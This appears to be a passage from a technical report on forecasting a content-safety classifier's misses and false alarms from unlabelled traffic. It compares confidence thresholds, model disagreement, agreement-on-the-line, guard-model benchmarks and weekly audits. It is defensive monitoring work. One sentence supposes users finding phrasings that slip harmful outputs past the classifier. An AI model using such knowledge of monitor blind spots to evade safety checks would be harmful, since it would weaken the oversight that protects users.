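Misses and false alarms need separate predictions, because false alarms make up most of the total and can hide a change in misses. In the running example, 880 of the 1,060 errors are false alarms and 180 are misses. If misses double to 360 the following month while false alarms fall to 650, the total falls to 1,010. Someone who had only a forecast of total errors, even a perfect one, would think the classifier had improved.

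Most methods for forecasting errors without new labels predict only the total. They combine labelled data from one source, such as an old audit, with unlabelled data from another, such as this week's traffic.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled data.
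2. Find the confidence level that has the same share of the labelled data below it.
3. Count the share of new outputs below that level. This is the predicted error rate.

The error rate in the running example is 1.06%. The 1,060 least confident outputs have confidence below about 66%, assuming scores are spread evenly within each row. If 1,500 of the next 100,000 outputs fall below 66%, the predicted error rate is 1.5%.

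With two labels, this means counting the outputs whose scores fall within a band around 0.5. Confidence below 66% corresponds to a score between about 0.34 and 0.66, and the labelled errors determine the width of the band. The outputs in the band need not be the wrong ones, as long as their number rises and falls with the number of errors.

An operator could also use a separate limit on each side of the threshold, although Garg and colleagues do not test this. In the example, about 180 outputs score between 0.455 and 0.5, which matches the number of misses, and about 880 score between 0.5 and 0.89, which matches the number of false alarms. Counting later outputs in each range would give separate forecasts of misses and false alarms. But if users find a phrasing that gets 100 more harmful outputs past the classifier with scores near 0.05, misses rise from 180 to 280 while the counts in both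 ranges stay the same.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of change, because the same scores are compatible with different labels. In the example, if the share of flagged outputs rises from 1.7% to 2.5% and the calibration curve stays the same, the rise implies about 180 misses and 1,290 false alarms per 100,000 outputs. If the distribution of scores within each class stays the same instead, it implies about 360 misses and 870 false alarms.

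The method did better than its competitors in most of the paper's tests, which mainly used images. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, its accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 11.0 for forecasts based on average confidence and 16.7 for those based on disagreement between two models. On images of types of object missing from the training data, the better version of the method was still off by 7 to 18 points.

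Forecast errors would probably be smaller for a classifier that is right 99% of the time, but they would need to be much smaller for the forecasts to be useful, because doubling the misses in the running example adds only 0.18 points to the total error rate. Temperature scaling would not help, because with two labels it leaves the same outputs below the confidence limit.

### Disagreement between separately trained models

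Another way to estimate the error rate is to train the same model twice, changing only the random seed, and measure how often the two copies disagree on unlabelled outputs. If two copies of the example classifier disagreed on 900 of 100,000 outputs, the estimate would be 0.9%.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the rate at which two copies of a model disagreed was close to their error rate on several image datasets. When both copies learned from the same data, the true error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. This is surprising because two models with a 1% error rate could disagree on anything from 0% to 2% of outputs.

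The rate at which two copies of a classifier disagree provably equals, on average, the rate at which one copy is wrong, if the copies are calibrated as a group. Calibration here means that, of the outputs that 30% of all possible copies would flag, 30% are harmful. Two random copies disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of these outputs. A random copy misses harmful content in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of them and raises false alarms on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, so it is also wrong on 42%. If only 10% of the outputs were harmful, the copies would still disagree on 42%, but each would be wrong on an average of 34%.

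The calculation also shows why the condition is unrealistic for a safety classifier. If it holds for each label, misses and false alarms must be equally common, but the running example has 180 misses and 880 false alarms. A weaker version of the condition pools the two labels and allows unequal numbers, but the disagreement rate then predicts only total errors. Under either version, harmful outputs that every copy passes add nothing to the disagreement rate.

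Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the method is circular because checking whether the copies are calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration gets worse as the copies disagree more, which makes the estimate less reliable in the cases where it would be most useful.

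Results on changed data are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained models on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as sketches. With pretrained models, disagreement roughly matched the error rate for all but three combinations of styles. The large error on CivilComments is more relevant to moderation and suggests that operators should not use disagreement as a direct estimate of the error rate.

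### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement between models to estimate how much accuracy changes on new data. They measure how often each pair of models agrees on the labelled data and on the new data. They convert these shares with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. If the converted values lie on a straight line, the same line should also predict accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the labelled data.

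Suppose three classifiers have these agreement rates:

| Pair | Old data | Old, probit | New data | New, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 1.64 | 90.6% | 1.32 |
| A and C | 93% | 1.48 | 88.1% | 1.18 |
| B and C | 90% | 1.28 | 84.7% | 1.02 |

Each classifier's probit value on the new data is about 0.8 times its value on the old data. If classifier A was 94% accurate on the old data, its probit value was 1.55. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.24, which converts back to an accuracy of about 89% on the new data. A refined version of this method also uses each classifier's agreement with the others on the new data, and needs at least three classifiers.

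The operator can check the method without labels by seeing whether the agreement rates form a line. On eight image datasets where they did, the refined version's average error was 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On two where they did not, including images of cancer tissue, it was about 5 percentage points. Three classifiers give only three points on the plot, so a convincing check requires more classifiers. Baek and colleagues used at least 50 models for each dataset.

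The models must also make errors that differ enough from one another, which is a problem for guard models built by lightly retraining an existing language model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make different versions of one base model. Starting the final layer from different random values gave good forecasts, but reordering the training data or using different parts of it left the versions too similar. For answers to questions about Reddit posts, the relative error of the forecast was 3.5% with random final layers and 9.6% to 13.9% with the other two methods.

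The method also worked on text with models built from different base models. This option is more practical for guard models that write "safe" or "unsafe", since these usually keep the base model's final layer. All the guards would have to apply the same policy, or differences between policies would look like errors. Another limitation is that the method forecasts accuracy, which is a poor guide to misses when harm is rare.

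### Tests on moderation and language-model judges

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies similar ideas to moderation, but still does not use audited production errors. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares each new batch of text with a reference batch to decide when a toxicity classifier needs updating. It monitors changes in wording, harm aimed at identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, the level of toxic risk and the risk of misses. The monitor for misses used true labels in the experiments, so the results do not show how well an operator could detect misses without them. For live use, the paper suggests substitutes such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models.

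*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) estimates whether a safety classifier's verdict is correct from the classifier's internal state. It uses a separate estimator for each verdict to distinguish misses from false alarms, and monitors the estimates for signs that traffic has changed. The tests used single exchanges in English and simulated changes in traffic. An operator would need access to the classifier's internals, which commercial services rarely provide.

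Agreement between judges can rise for bad reasons. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six language models judged how well AI agents had used software tools. They agreed on 79.1% of verdicts with a reference answer and 92.6% without one. The paper attributes the increase to the prompt, which pushed the judges towards a narrower range of verdicts, rather than to real consensus. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that, when the data changes, agreement can increase even if predictions are consistently wrong, and confidence may no longer track accuracy. To address this, it combines a specialised model with a broadly trained one. This combination generally forecast accuracy better than the methods it was compared with.

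### One benchmark's result on other traffic

Operators often choose the guard model with the best published benchmark score, treating that score as a forecast of errors in use. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 prompts from four datasets. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 67,521 prompts taken from web text, and BeaverTails supplied 11,553 with human labels. The other 257 were harmful requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which researchers wrote to test safeguards. The table gives miss rates for six of the models.

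| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 20% | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| Nemotron Safety | 27% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 33% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 62% | 35% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama Guard | 78% | 37% | 8% | 7% |
| EthicalEye | 29% | 69% | 93% | 77% |

An operator who used Llama Guard's result on HarmBench to predict its miss rate on RealToxicityPrompts would be wrong by a factor of ten. The ranking of the models is more consistent across datasets than their miss rates are. Across all 14 models, miss rates on the two large datasets have a rank correlation of 0.65, which rises to 0.94 when three small text classifiers, including EthicalEye, are left out. But Qwen Guard, which had the lowest miss rate on both large datasets, had the highest of the remaining 11 models on StrongREJECT.

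The best choice of classifier can depend on the mix of traffic. Nemotron Safety missed fewer harmful prompts than WildGuard overall, mainly because 73% of the harmful prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts. WildGuard would miss fewer if less than about 43% of harmful traffic resembled that dataset and the rest resembled BeaverTails.

Miss rates also varied by type of harm, from an average of 22% for suicide and self-harm to 57% for threats. This is weak evidence that threats are inherently harder to detect, because all the suicide and self-harm prompts came from BeaverTails, while most of the threats came from RealToxicityPrompts, on which the models generally missed more.

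Some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors. The RealToxicityPrompts labels came from applying a cut-off of 0.5 to Perspective API toxicity scores, averaged over each prompt and the text that followed it. The guards judged only the prompt, so they could not detect harm in the text that followed. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered Qwen Guard's miss rate on the whole benchmark from 29% to 8% without changing any of its decisions.

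The benchmark is even less useful for predicting false alarms, because every safe prompt came from RealToxicityPrompts. Based on the published precision and recall, Qwen Guard flagged about 46% of these prompts and ShieldGemma about 12%. Harsh and colleagues ranked the models by recall and counted Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have moved the model from first place to tenth.

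A benchmark can help an operator shortlist similar guards, but the operator has to measure their error rates on its own traffic.

### Comparing the candidate measurements

| Measurement | Errors it could predict | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Band share | False alarms and close misses, week by week | More harmful outputs with very low scores |
| ECE | Total errors | Confidence that changes while decisions stay the same |
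| Calibration near the threshold | Both kinds of error within the band | A new mix of texts with the same scores |
| Conformal undecided rate | Both kinds, when comparing classifiers | New content in either class |
| Judge disagreement | Combined errors of the two judges | Errors that both judges make |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | Errors left after review | A different review budget or mix of traffic |
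| Small audit | False alarms, and misses if harm is common | Rater mistakes or too few harmful outputs |

The best evidence that **band share** predicts error rates comes from average thresholded confidence, which is a band share with a fitted band width. This evidence supports comparing one classifier's band share from week to week more than comparing different classifiers, whose scores may be on different scales.

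ECE seems to predict misses poorly. Across the six general-purpose models that Hu tested on Safety-Flag, its rank correlation was 0.71 with the false-alarm rate and −0.20 with the miss rate. Six models are too few to be sure. Hu also measured ECE and the errors on the same items, which should have made prediction easier.

**Calibration near the threshold** can give a separate forecast for each kind of error. In the running example, 10% of outputs that score 0.3–0.5 and 24% of those that score 0.5–0.7 are harmful. If 1,000 outputs fall in the lower range next week and 600 in the upper, the forecast is 100 misses and 456 false alarms. This forecast leaves out errors outside the band, and the harm frequencies may not transfer to another product. Wu and Resnick found that a YouTube comment with a toxicity score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same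 score.

The **conformal undecided rate** is fairer than band share for comparing classifiers because it depends on the order of the scores, not their scale. At the same permitted error rates, a classifier with fewer undecided outputs separates the two classes better. However, the undecided rate is a less sensitive measure of change over time. In the running example, 20% of harmful outputs and 1.1% of benign ones are undecided. If the prevalence of harmful outputs doubled to 2%, misses would also double, but the undecided rate would rise only from 1.3% to 1.5%.

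A large rise in **judge disagreement** is more informative than a fall, because a fall may only mean that the judges have become more alike. If the classifier and a second judge each make 1,060 errors per 100,000 outputs, and they later disagree on more than 2,120 per 100,000, their combined number of errors must have risen.

The area under the risk–coverage curve is a less promising predictor than selective risk at the planned level of review. Both use old labels, and neither separates misses from false alarms.

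A **small audit** measures errors directly, so its main weakness is noise, especially in the count of misses. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tries to improve estimates based on 20 to 100 labels by adding several classifiers' scores on unlabelled data, and its tests include toxicity detection. If 1% of outputs in ordinary traffic are harmful, a sample that small would usually contain no more than one or two of them.

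Labels can also be used to correct a judge's count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows in simulations that the correction stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, provided the judge's own error rates do not. Suppose a judge rereads everything the example classifier passed, catching 80% of the misses and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the benign outputs. It flags 0.645% in total, and the corrected share of misses is:

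(0.645% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%) ≈ 0.18%

This is the true figure, equal to 180 misses. If the judge's false-alarm rate rises to 0.6% and the operator doesn't notice, the same formula gives 0.31%, or about 300 misses, although the classifier has not changed.

### A weekly test

An operator can find out which of these measurements predict error rates on its own traffic by making forecasts and checking them against audits. The classifier, its instructions, the policy and the definition of each measurement should stay fixed during the test. Each week, the operator records the measurements and separate forecasts for misses and false alarms before anyone labels the audit sample. Measurements that need labels, such as calibration near the threshold, must use labels from earlier weeks.

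The simplest baseline forecast is that this week's error rates will equal last week's. Suppose last week's audit found 880 false alarms, and the number of outputs that score between 0.5 and 0.89 has since risen from 880 to 1,000. The band forecast is 1,000 false alarms, and the baseline forecast is 880. If the new audit finds 930, the baseline forecast is closer.

A model's most recent score is often a good forecast of its next one. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated examples from fields such as medicine, law and patents. Using only the most recent score reduced forecast error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly ones, compared with averaging all past scores. Methods that model the whole series of past scores did even better on the monthly data.

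Misses may need a different baseline, because weekly audits give imprecise estimates of them. With 2,000 labels, the standard error is about 75 misses. If the true number stayed at 180, last week's estimate would typically differ from this week's by 106, while the average of the previous 12 weeks would typically differ by 78. A measurement should have to predict misses better than both of these baselines.

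The operator can then compare average forecast errors over, say, 26 weeks, which would take 52,000 labels. If a measurement were no better than the baseline, its forecast would be closer than the baseline's in 18 or more of the 26 weeks about 4% of the time, treating the weeks as independent. If seven independent measurements were all no better than the baseline, at least one would reach 18 weeks about 24% of the time. Any measurement that appears to beat the baseline therefore needs a second test on later weeks.

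Choosing between classifiers requires a separate comparison. The operator can run several on the same audited outputs and check whether a measurement ranks them correctly. Thomas and colleagues found that using the last monthly score as the forecast improved accuracy but did not help to choose the best model, because much of the improvement came from changes that affected all the models. To compare classifiers within each harm category, the operator would have to combine many weeks of audits for enough harmful examples.

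The test period should also include some real changes, such as a new generating model or a new product feature. If error rates hardly change for six months, using last week's rate as the forecast will be almost impossible to beat, and the operator will not learn which measurement would have predicted a change.
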